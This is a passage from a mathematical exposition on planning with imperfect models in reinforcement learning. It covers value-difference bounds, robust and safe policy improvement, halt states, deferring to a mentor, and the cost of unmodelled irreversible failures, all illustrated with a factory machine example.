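We can check this on the machine in run mode. Suppose the model has no breakdowns or wrecks, but in reality each step wrecks the machine with probability 0.01. In the model, a working machine has value 100 and a wrecked one has value 0, so the one-step error in the working state is $-0.01\times100=-1$. The machine survives each step with probability 0.99, so the occupancy of the working state is $0.01/(1-0.99\times0.99)=0.5025$. The two kernels have the same transitions from the wrecked state, so time spent there adds nothing to the difference. The total difference is $99\times0.5025\times(-1)=-49.75$, which matches the drop from 100 in the model to the true value of 50.25.

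### Occupancy in the truth and occupancy in the model

Exchanging the roles of the two kernels gives a second identity:

$$V^\circ(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \hat d(s)\sum_{s'}\big(P^\circ_s(s')-\hat P_s(s')\big)V^\circ(s').$$

Now the weights $\hat d$ come from the model and the scores come from the true model. In the example, the machine always works in the model, so the weight is 1, but the true value of a working machine is only 50.25. The product is again $99\times1\times(-0.5025)=-49.75$.

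In the first version the planner can compute the scores $\hat V$ in advance, but learns the weights only by running the policy in the real system. The second version lets the planner compute the weights by simulation. The true values are unknown, but they lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. So if the planner has a bound $e(s)$ on the total variation error of each row, the value difference is at most

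$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s\hat d(s)\,e(s),$$

which needs no real data beyond whatever went into $e$. For the machine this gives 99, about twice the actual difference.

An error in a rarely visited state usually causes little loss. Suppose the breakdown probability is 0.05 in both the model and the true system, but the model omits a 0.01 probability that each repair wrecks the machine. Under the model, the machine spends 4.7 per cent of its discounted time in the broken state, so the bound is 4.67. The actual loss is 4.25. The same error in the working state causes a loss of 46.25.

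A model error in a state the policy rarely visits can still cause a large loss if the error is large and the damage is permanent. If every breakdown in the true model wrecks the machine, it breaks down only once, so the true occupancy of the broken state falls to 0.8 per cent, but the loss is 78.5.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, use the model's occupancy to bound regret. They add the average row errors for two policies, the best one in the true model and the best one in the learned model, and multiply the sum by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The midpoint argument that halved the bound in the simulation lemma halves this one too. The planner doesn't know the first policy or, in their setting, the rewards yet, so they replace both policies with the one that accumulates the most error in the model. Their training method collects data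 more often from variants of the environment where it estimates a larger model error.

### The shortfall outside a robust set

The identity also applies to the robust value $\underline V$ of a policy over a rectangular set. Define the optimism of the set in state $s$, where the policy takes action $a$, as

$$o(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\underline V(s')-\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)\underline V(s').$$

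Comparing the truth with the worst kernel in the set gives

$$\underline V(s_0)-V^\circ(s_0)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\circ(s)\,o(s).$$

Petrik and Russel's condition for a valid guarantee is that $o(s)\le0$ in every state. For a given starting state, the guarantee also holds if the average of $o(s)$, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, is not positive, so caution in one state can offset optimism in another.

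If the true row in state $s$ lies at total variation distance $\varepsilon(s)$ from its set, then $o(s)$ is at most $\varepsilon(s)$ times the span of $\underline V$, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Hence

$$V^\circ(s_0)\ \ge\ \underline V(s_0)-\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{span}(\underline V)}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\circ(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

This floor is exact when the machine has a breakdown probability of 0.05 and a wreck probability of 0.01. The working state has an occupancy of 0.4903 and the span is 95.28, so the shortfall is 46.25 and running earns 49.03.

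The weights in this lower bound depend on which policy the planner chooses. Each policy's robust value is its true value plus its accumulated optimism, so choosing the highest robust value favours policies that spend their time where the ambiguity set is too optimistic. Random errors are enough to make the chosen policy's robust value too high on average. Suppose twenty operating modes all have a true value of 90, and their robust values contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 3. The mode with the highest robust value then has a robust value of 95.6 on average but earns 90.

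### Error functions that vary by state

A planner who knows which rows of the transition matrix are doubtful can penalize them separately. Chow and colleagues consider a company that knows the true performance of its current policy, the baseline. The company also has a simulator and a function $e(s,a)$ that bounds the simulator's error at each state and action. It wants a safe policy, meaning one that performs at least as well as the baseline in the real system.

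Their simplest method solves an ordinary decision problem in the simulator with reduced rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and errors in total variation, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a).$$

A policy's value with these rewards is its simulated value minus the bound that uses the model's occupancy, so it never exceeds the true value as long as the error function is correct. The company adopts the resulting policy if its adjusted value exceeds the baseline's performance, and otherwise keeps the baseline. A second method computes the robust policy for a ball of radius $e(s,a)$ around each row and applies the same test to its robust value. This value is never below the adjusted one, so the robust method accepts a new policy whenever the first method does, and sometimes when the first method does not.

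For both methods Chow and colleagues state that the regret is at most

$$\min\Big\{\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d^{*}(s)\,e(s,\pi^*(s)),\ \ \text{regret of the baseline}\Big\},$$

where $d^*$ is the occupancy of the best policy $\pi^*$ under the true kernel. A planner who simply trusts the simulator gets the same expression with the largest error anywhere in place of the average, and no guarantee of safety.

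The bound is correct for the robust method, but its proof for the reward-adjusted method has a gap. The proof assumes that adjusted values stay within the ordinary range, but penalties can push them far below it. Suppose the machine never fails in reality, but the simulator gives running a 0.0001 chance of leading to a state about which the planner knows nothing. In that state the model error is 1 and the penalty is 99 per step, and the simulated machine never leaves. Running then has an adjusted value of about 1. If the baseline is safe mode and its model is exact, the company stays in safe mode and loses 10, although the stated bound is 1.98. Under the robust method, running has a value of 98.06, so the company adopts it. Replacing $d^*$ with the best policy's occupancy in the simulator repairs the bound for the reward-adjusted method.

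*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that comparing a new policy's worst case with the baseline's performance can also rule out obvious improvements. In its example, each policy makes a choice with a known reward and then passes through an uncertain state that yields either 10 or −10. The baseline earns 0 from the choice, and a better policy earns 1. When the baseline's performance must also be estimated, the usual test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy. But both policies pass through the same uncertain state, so the new one earns 1 more whichever reward that state yields.

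Petrik and colleagues therefore maximize the worst-case *improvement*,

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big(V^\pi_P-V^{\pi_B}_P\big),$$

in which both policies face the same kernel. The baseline $\pi_B$ itself scores zero, so the solution is safe if the true kernel is in the set. The regret bound gains a second term for errors in the states that the baseline visits. The best solution may have to randomize, and finding it is NP-hard.

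Their practical algorithm sets the error to zero for every action that the baseline would take, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust one. They justify this partly by noting that the data usually come from the baseline, so the rows for those actions are well estimated. But any remaining error in those rows puts the true model outside the set that the algorithm uses, and the safety proof no longer applies. By the identity, if the baseline's rows are off by at most 0.0001 and the error function is right elsewhere, the new policy can be worse than the baseline by at most 1.98 at $\gamma=0.99$.

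Petrik and colleagues test the methods on a simulated website whose customers move over a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows. The baseline is the best policy that ignores the rows. With few samples, treating the simulator as accurate can do much worse than this baseline. The reward-adjusted method is safe but extremely conservative, the robust method is less conservative, and the approximate regret method improves on the baseline even with few samples. The samples came from a uniformly random policy, so the result doesn't depend on having especially good data for the baseline's actions. In a second test, a battery operator trades electricity at uncertain prices, and the regret method again does best in most cases, though the results average only five runs.

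### Training a simulator against the policies that will use it

An error function describes the rows that a simulator gets wrong. One can also improve the simulator where errors matter most. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes to choose the simulator $\hat P$ by

$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|V^\pi_{P^\circ}-V^\pi_{\hat P}\big|,$$

the largest error in the value of any policy of interest. Ordinary training minimizes the average prediction error over the data, which can be tiny although one policy finds the flaw. Suppose 1 per cent of a factory's records come from run mode, where the simulator is wrong by 0.01, and the rest come from safe mode, where it is exact. The average error is 0.0001, but a policy that always runs the machine loses 49.75.

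The paper's guarantees account for this with a coverage constant $\kappa$, the largest ratio between a policy's expected discounted visits to a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. For the faulty row in the example, the ratio is $50.25/0.01=5{,}025$. Multiplying the average error by this ratio and by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives exactly 49.75. If a policy reaches a state that is missing from the data, $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

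The paper defines an "Error-MDP" to find the policies that expose model errors. It has the true transitions, but its reward at each state and action is the Wasserstein distance between the true and simulated next-state distributions. If each policy's simulated value has a slope of at most $L_v$ across states, the largest gap between a policy's true and simulated values is at most $\gamma L_v$ times the highest return in the Error-MDP. The proof applies the value-difference identity and bounds each one-step error by $L_v$ times the Wasserstein distance.

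The paper calls this a duality but proves only an upper bound. A policy can collect a high return in the Error-MDP even when the simulator estimates its value exactly, for instance if the simulator confuses two distant states of equal value. So although seeking out errors is a reasonable way to choose data, the theorem doesn't show that it finds the worst policy.

In each cycle, the training algorithm trains a critic to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, trains the simulator to reduce the difference, and collects new real data where the critic still finds large errors. In the five control tasks with sparse data in sensitive regions, this reduces prediction error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error over all states falls in four tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, it rises from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in the sensitive region falls from 0.178 to 0.081.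 The comparison simulator trains only on the initial, biased data, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the new objective from the benefit of better data.

A second experiment trains each simulator on a million real steps, then trains a new policy only in that simulator and measures its return in the real task. Policies trained in the critic-guided simulators come close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained in simulators fitted by maximum likelihood to data from a reward-seeking policy fail in three.

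The "real" environments here are simulated, so visiting a dangerous region does no damage. The method needs real transitions from the regions where the simulator is least accurate, and an operator with only one machine can't collect them if doing so would wreck it.

### A halt state for unfamiliar actions

When more data are unavailable or too dangerous to collect, the planner can discourage the policy from visiting states where the model is inaccurate. An early example is MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020), which learns from a fixed dataset. It adds an artificial, low-reward halt state to the model and sends every unfamiliar state-action pair there. This state exists only in the planner's model, unlike the fail-states that some learning theory assumes.

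A short argument shows what such a state can guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the halt state earns nothing for ever, and the model is within total variation $\alpha$ of the truth for every pair that the planner treats as familiar. Imagine changing the true system so that unfamiliar pairs lead to the halt state there too. This can only lower a policy's value. The changed system and the planner's model now differ by at most $\alpha$ in every row, so the two-model bound gives

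$$V^\pi_{P^\circ}\ \ge\ V^\pi_{\text{halt}}-L(\alpha).$$

The true behaviour of the unfamiliar pairs doesn't appear in the bound, however badly the original model described it, but the planner gives up any reward those pairs might have yielded. If the factory has never run its machine, the halt model assigns a first run a value of 1, so the planner stays in safe mode even if the machine would never have broken.

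The argument depends on how familiarity is tested. A halt state guards against actions the data don't cover, but not against outcomes missing from the data on well-covered actions. If the factory has records of 1,370 runs without a wreck, any test based on counts will treat running as familiar. The planner then runs the machine, and loses 9.0 if the true wreck probability is 0.001.

### Deferring to a mentor

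A planner that avoids every unfamiliar action never learns which ones are harmless. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) lets a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, act in the planner's place. The environment need not be Markov, so what happens next may depend on the entire history.

The agent starts with a countable class of world-models, gives each a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 0.95, and finds the policy with the best worst-case value over them. This is a robust policy whose ambiguity set changes with the evidence. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their current weights, and computes what the mentor would earn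 in that world. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class, that the class of mentor-models contains the mentor's policy, and that true rewards stay above some positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

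Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that depends on the history and the action just chosen, such as running the machine for the first time. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero for ever once $E$ has happened. The class must contain this copy too, which holds if checking for $E$ fits within the computing limits that define the class. If $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the truth and $c_E=w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, then

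$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The mentor may still cause $E$. Nobody has to describe $E$ or know in advance that it is bad. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-8}$.

In the proof, the truth and its copy predict the same observations until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. While the copy's weight is above $1-\beta$, the agent must consider it. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds something better or defers. To show that the copy keeps enough weight, the proof uses the fact that, under the true environment, the inverse of the truth's posterior weight is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present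 one. The probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of $c$ is at most $1/c$. With probability at least $1-1/c$, the truth's weight therefore always stays above $1/c$ of its initial value, and the fixed ratio gives the same bound for the copy until $E$ happens.

This last step fails when the truth is outside the class, because evidence can count against any model indefinitely, so no model's weight is guaranteed to stay above a positive bound. The rest of the argument doesn't need the truth, since a copy of any other model that drops to zero reward after $E$ would deter the agent equally well. A suitable prior can provide such a bound for these copies combined. Suppose we group all models that agree until $E$ happens, and the zero-reward version in every group has at least a share $c$ of the group's prior weight. These shares don't change before $E$, so until then the zero-reward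 versions hold a combined weight of at least $c$. If $1-\beta\le c$, the agent must consider at least one of them, so it never causes $E$ first, whether or not the truth is in the class.

The claim that the agent eventually matches the mentor cannot be repaired this way. Its proof requires the most probable models to converge to the truth, which they cannot do if the class excludes it. Suppose no model in the class allows a wreck on any run after the first. The agent leaves the first run to the mentor. After that run goes well, running is no longer unprecedented, and the surviving models assign it a value of 95 or more. The agent then prefers running to safe mode, even though each further run has a 0.01 chance of a wreck. If the class had contained the true model and the agent had kept it among the models it considers, the worst-case value of running would have been at most about 50, and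 the agent would have stayed in safe mode.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the assumption is harmless if the class contains every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate. They concede that this makes the agent intractable. Their performance results also have no rate, so the results don't bound how long the agent might do worse than its mentor.

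## Unmodelled absorbing states under discounting

When rewards are bounded and the planner discounts the future, the loss from leaving an absorbing state out of the model shrinks to zero as the probability of reaching that state does. This follows from the floor $\underline V-L(\varepsilon)$, because $L$ is continuous and $L(0)=0$. The fall can still be steep. For the machine in run mode, with breakdown probability $b$ and wreck probability $q$, solving the one-step equation gives

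$$v=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)+\gamma(1-\gamma)\,b+\gamma\,q}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the denominator is $0.01+0.0099\,b+0.99\,q$, so raising the wreck probability $q$ increases it 100 times as much as raising the breakdown probability $b$ by the same amount. This factor of 100 is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Repairable and permanent failure

The two true models described earlier are both at distance 0.01 from the planner's set. If the extra 0.01 of probability goes to repairable breakdowns, running earns 94.39, which is 0.89 less than the promised 95.28. If it goes to wrecks, running earns 49.03, a shortfall of 46.25.

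The occupancy-weighted floor already contains the span of the policy's values over all states. To separate the two cases, it is enough to count only the next states whose probability differs between the truth and the nearest model in the set. Let the span be the highest value, in that nearest model, among the states that lose probability, minus the lowest among those that gain it. The one-step error is then at most $\varepsilon$ times the span in every row, and since the occupancy weights sum to 1,

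$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\cdot\text{span}}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the repairable case, a working machine has a value of 95.28 and a broken one 94.33. The span is therefore 0.95, and the bound on the loss is 0.94, close to the actual loss of 0.89. With a wreck, the span is 95.28 and the bound is 94.3, about twice the actual loss, because the bound counts a new wreck at every step.

*Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) defines total variation as the largest difference in expectation over functions whose span is at most 1, so the key inequality follows directly from the definition. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) also replaces the span of the value with its upper bound, the span of the rewards divided by $1-\gamma$. The result holds for any problem, but the upper bound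 is 100 for the machine whether it breaks down or wrecks, so the replacement discards the span of the value, which is the only quantity that distinguishes the two failures.

Failures that take a long time to repair lie between these extremes. Suppose the extra failure has probability 0.01 and stops the machine for $k$ steps. A failed machine is then worth $\gamma^k$ times as much as a working one.

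| Steps to repair | Span | Value of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 94.39 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 87.40 |
| 100 | 60.4 | 59.63 |
| 500 | 94.7 | 49.19 |
| never | 95.3 | 49.03 |

Under discounting, taking five effective horizons to repair a failure loses almost as much value as never repairing it. Permanence is therefore not a special case, and a planner who considers only strictly irreversible states will overlook others that are nearly as bad.

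The planner can compute the span only for states it has listed. If it lists only "working" and "broken", the span is 0.95, and the planner calculates that a row error of 0.01 reduces value by at most 0.94. If the missing state is the wreck, the actual loss is about fifty times that. The only safe value to assign to an unlisted state is the lowest possible one, which makes the span as large as the value of a working machine.

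### Sets that already allow for a wreck

The span is much smaller when each row's set is a full total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ over all states, the wreck included. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. From any state the adversary can move $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, so

$$M\ \le\ 1+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)M+\sigma m\big].$$

Subtracting $m$ from both sides, and using $\gamma m\le m$, gives a span of at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. For $\sigma=0.05$ that is 16.8.

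Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a slightly looser version, $1/(\gamma\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\})$, which is 20.2 here. They use it to show that learning a robust policy for a total variation ball never takes more samples, in order of magnitude, than learning an ordinary optimal policy. For $H$ undiscounted steps, Lu and colleagues obtain $(1-(1-\sigma)^H)/\sigma$, and Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, obtain its limit, $1/\sigma$, for long-run average rewards. All of these bounds hold because an adversary with a full ball can impose a wreck probability of $\sigma$ on every state, so no state can be worth much more than the worst one.

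With a span of 16.8, if the true model lies 0.01 outside the ball, the loss is at most 16.6, compared with 94.3 for the planner's original set. If the worst state has a robust value of zero, the limit tightens to 2.4. The protection depends on the ball covering the wreck. A ball of radius 0.05 over "working" and "broken" alone has a span of 1 and excludes the wreck.

The fail-state assumption does not help here, because a planner who has overlooked the wreck has a nominal model without a fail state. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) calls the assumption mild and gives the example of a robot that falls and cannot get up, in a physics simulator or in hardware. The example is a good reason to expect such states in practice, but not to expect that the planner has modelled them.

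### The half-loss point and the switch to safe mode

With no ordinary breakdowns, the machine behaves like the leaking state that Lobel and Parr use to show that their bound is tight. Running is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-q))$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ is 90.99 for $q=0.001$, 83.47 for $q=0.002$ and 50.25 for $q=0.01$. Running loses half its value when $q=(1-\gamma)/\gamma\approx0.0101$, at which point the machine lasts 99 steps on average. The same loss occurs at $q\approx0.11$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and at $q\approx0.001$ for $\gamma=0.999$.

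The planner's choice goes wrong well before that. Safe mode is worth 90, so running stops being the better option at $q\approx0.0011$. If the machine also breaks down with probability 0.05, this threshold falls to about 0.0006. The robust policy keeps running on either side of the threshold, because every model in the planner's set has $q=0$. The resulting loss is almost zero just above the threshold, but grows to 6.5 at $q=0.002$ and nearly 40 at $q=0.01$.

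For a safe mode that earns $r$ per step, the switch is at

$$q=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

With $r=0.99$ it is at about one in ten thousand. A good safe alternative thus makes the choice more sensitive to an overlooked wreck.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with a similar choice. Each delivery earns 100 points and each time step subtracts 1. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1 per cent chance per trip of being destroyed by someone. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes direct is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

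Baumann and colleagues use the robot to argue that an expected value can be a poor guide to how a single agent fares over a long life, and they leave the connection with discounting open. For this robot it is easy to work out. If the planner discounts by 0.99 per trip, the direct route is worth

$$\frac{89.1}{1-0.99\times0.99}\approx4{,}480$$

and the safe route 8,000. The average per trip misleads because it leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot will never make, and an expected discounted sum includes them. The direct route wins only if the discount factor per trip is below 0.92. When the discount applies to time steps instead, the shorter trips help the direct route, and the safe one is better only for effective horizons above roughly 1,200 steps.

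A planner whose model omits the crowd values the direct route at 9,000 and picks it. The route's true value is half that, as the half-loss formula predicts for a 1 per cent risk at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Finite horizons

If the machine runs for $T$ steps without discounting, it survives all $T$ transitions with probability $(1-q)^T$ and earns $(1-(1-q)^T)/q$ on average. For $T=100$, this average is 95.2 at $q=0.001$ and 63.4 at $q=0.01$. The loss equals the finite-horizon bound for one policy in two models. Here too the value is continuous in $q$, and the loss becomes severe once $q$ is comparable to $1/T$.

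The timing of the reward also matters. Suppose the factory receives nothing during the first 100 transitions, then receives 100 only if the machine still works. The expected payment at $q=0.01$ is then 36.6 instead of 63.4.

So does the time at which a wreck becomes possible. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, extend the simulation lemma to discounted episodes of $T$ steps. They show that if the model is wrong only in states that the process reaches during the last $L$ steps, the bound shrinks by the factor

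$$\frac{\gamma^{T-L}(1-\gamma^L)}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $T=100$ and $L=10$ the factor is 0.061. The machine's discounted loss shrinks by more than this. At $q=0.01$ it falls from 19.9 to 0.17, a ratio of less than 1 per cent. Tessler and Mannor's bound still counts each late error as losing the value of a full horizon, but a wreck near the end loses only the value of the few steps that remain.

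*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) applies the survival formula to robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. If the risk of entering an irrecoverable state at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the chance of avoiding all such states is the product of the factors $1-\varepsilon_t$, which tends to zero if the risk stays above some positive level. Resetting every $T$ steps keeps the risk within an episode to at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk at any step. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this bound is 63 per cent for 100 steps and over 99.99 per cent for 1,000, so it is weak unless episodes are short. Resetting helps more by undoing the damage, so that a failure that would have been permanent lasts at most $T$ steps.

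Their benchmark isolates this effect by pairing each irreversible task with a reversible twin. In one pair, a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table. In the irreversible version, the arm can never recover an object that falls off. In the twin, a shelf just below the edge catches the object within the arm's reach. Objects leave the table equally often in both. As the target moves closer to the edge, the share of test runs that end in an irrecoverable state rises from 10 to 95 per cent in the irreversible version and stays at zero in the twin. The share also stays at zero for robots that train with resets.

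The pairing is the experimental counterpart of comparing a breakdown with a wreck at the same distance. However, the robots learn in the environment that contains the hazard, so the experiment measures the loss caused by irreversibility itself and does not test a plan made without knowledge of that irreversibility.

### One-off penalties

So far a wreck has cost only future earnings, which discounting limits to 100. It may also cause damage elsewhere, such as a fire. Let a wreck carry a single penalty $C$, due on entering the wreck state. Then

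$$v=\frac{1-\gamma qC}{1-\gamma(1-q)},$$

and near $q=0$ the value falls at the rate

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+C\Big),$$

which is $99\,(100+C)$ at $\gamma=0.99$. This is the span form again, because the penalty widens the gap between a working machine and a wreck from 100 to $100+C$.

| Penalty $C$ | Value of running at $q=0.001$ | Safe mode is better above $q=$ |
|---|---|---|
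| 0 | 90.99 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 81.98 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.00009 |
| 10,000 | −810 | 0.00001 |

For any fixed penalty $C$, the value is still continuous in $q$, so a small enough error does little harm. But if the planner cannot put an upper limit on $C$, no function of the distance bounds the loss, because for any positive $q$ and any proposed bound, a large enough $C$ makes the loss exceed that bound.

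In *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) seek guarantees for such problems, where a bound on the largest error over all states is often infinite. They divide each state's error by a weight $w(s)\ge1$ that can grow with the costs there. This requires a stable policy, meaning one under which the expected weight after one step is at most $\kappa$ times the current weight, with $\gamma\kappa<1$.

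Applied to the machine, the condition shows what the planner would have to know. Give the working state weight 1 and the state where the penalty falls due weight $C/100$, in proportion to the values at stake. Stability then requires

$$q\Big(\frac{C}{100}-1\Big)<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

For $C=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the wreck probability must be below about one in ten thousand. The method replaces a limit on the penalty with a limit on the penalty times its probability. The planner's policy must be stable in the true system as well as in the model, so a planner who does not know about the wreck cannot check the condition.

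Their inventory example avoids the difficulty. Stock can range from −500 to 500 units, and the extremes are very costly, but daily demand never exceeds 10, so under the model's best policy the stock soon settles between −8 and 2. The weighted bound is much tighter than the ordinary one in that region because the system can approach the costly states only gradually, whereas a wreck takes the machine from its best state to its worst in one step.

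### Failures too rare to appear in the data

At $q=0.001$, the probability of a thousand runs without a wreck is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. The factory needs about 2,670 runs without a wreck to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a wreck probability high enough to make safe mode the better choice. With a penalty of 1,000, it needs about 32,300.

This is less alarming when rewards are bounded and the horizon is short, because wrecks rare enough to be missing from the data reduce the expected return only slightly. Suppose the factory watches a thousand runs and then keeps running the machine unless it has seen a wreck. If the wreck probability is $q=0.002$, the factory sees no wreck with probability 0.135 and then loses 6.5 compared with safe mode, so its expected loss is 0.88. This is close to the largest expected loss from a missed danger at any wreck probability.

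Discounting no longer keeps the expected loss small when the horizon is as long as the record. At $\gamma=0.999$ the nominal value of running is 1,000 and safe mode is worth 900. If the wreck probability is 0.001, a thousand runs still pass without a wreck with probability 0.37, but the value of running falls to 500, so the expected loss is 147. A large penalty also makes the expected loss large at $\gamma=0.99$. With $C=10{,}000$ and $q=0.001$, the expected loss from missing the danger is 331, more than three times the nominal value of running at that discount factor.

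Shi and colleagues use a similar scale to prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn a robust policy. They construct problems in which one action reaches an absorbing state slightly more often than another. The state is a good one, with a reward of 1 at every step, and the probability of reaching it is a little above $1-\gamma$, or above $\sigma$ if that is larger. For a small ambiguity set, this probability is close to the half-loss point. Much rarer transitions hardly affect the value, and much more common ones are easier to estimate.

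These counts assume that every run is recorded. If the factory keeps logs only for machines that still work, the logs contain no wrecks, however many runs they cover. Even a complete record may not reveal which states are permanent. Some methods train a classifier to tell whether a recorded transition runs forward or backward in time, and treat transitions with a clear direction as irreversible. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that an object lying still looks the same in both directions, whether it is on the table or on the floor out of reach. The fall has a direction, so the classifier can detect entry into the permanent state, but only if the data include a fall.

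Their own test saves the complete state of a simulator, searches for a way back to the starting conditions and then restores the saved state. The resulting labels can overstate irreversibility because the search may miss a route back, although they describe the labels as a lower bound. Overstating irreversibility is the safer error for a planner. The test still needs a simulator in which the failure can happen, so it can show that a known failure is permanent but cannot discover one that nobody has modelled.

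## When an arbitrarily small error makes the value jump

When rewards are discounted, the loss from an unmodelled wreck goes to zero as the probability of the wreck goes to zero. Under two common objectives that don't use discounting, the loss can stay at its maximum however small that probability is.

### Long-run averages and the chance of reaching a goal

The long-run average reward of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under kernel $P$ is

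$$g^\pi_P(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) recommend this objective for problems without a natural discount factor. In game-playing programs, for instance, the discount factor often serves only to make the algorithm converge. The other objective is reachability, the probability that the process ever enters a given set of states.

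In run mode without wrecks, the machine works for a share $1/(1+b)$ of the time, so its average reward is at least 0.952 for every model in the planner's set. The robust policy is therefore to run the machine rather than use safe mode, which averages 0.9. If each step in run mode also wrecks the machine with probability $q>0$, the probability of an eventual wreck jumps from 0 to 1. The machine earns nothing after a wreck, so its average reward is exactly 0, whether $q$ is 0.01 or one in a trillion.

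The true model is at total variation distance $q$ from the ambiguity set, so the policy's value falls short of the guaranteed value by at least 0.952 at every positive distance. For this objective, therefore, no lower bound equal to the guaranteed value minus a term that shrinks to zero with the distance can hold in general.

The value can also jump upwards. *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) gives the example of a process that starts in a state with reward 0. In one model it stays there forever, and in the other it moves with probability $1/n$ per step to an absorbing state with reward 1. The long-run average reward is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, for every $n$.

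### Two limits that do not commute

For a fixed policy and kernel, $(1-\gamma)V$ tends to the long-run average as $\gamma$ goes to 1. In run mode,

$$(1-\gamma)\,v=\frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma b)+\gamma q}.$$

Letting $q$ go to zero and then $\gamma$ go to one gives $1/(1+b)$. Letting $\gamma$ go to one first gives 0, and it stays 0 as $q$ shrinks. If both move together, with $q=c(1-\gamma)$, the limit is $1/(1+b+c)$, so by choosing $c$ one can obtain any value in between. With $b=0$:

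| Wreck probability $q$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.9999$ | $\gamma=0.999999$ | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tight two-model bound $L(\varepsilon)$ behaves the same way. The product $(1-\gamma)L(\varepsilon)$ tends to 1 as $\gamma\to1$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, so the bound allows a total loss of value.

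Whether the jump matters in practice depends on how long the machine has to run. If a step takes a minute and $q$ is one in a million, the machine lasts almost two years on average. A factory that needs it for a month loses about 2 per cent of its expected earnings, although the long-run average is zero. But no amount of data can establish that the long-run average is positive, because a record without wrecks only puts an upper limit on $q$. A planner who relies on 0.952 has to know from another source that wrecks are impossible.

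### Models that allow the same transitions

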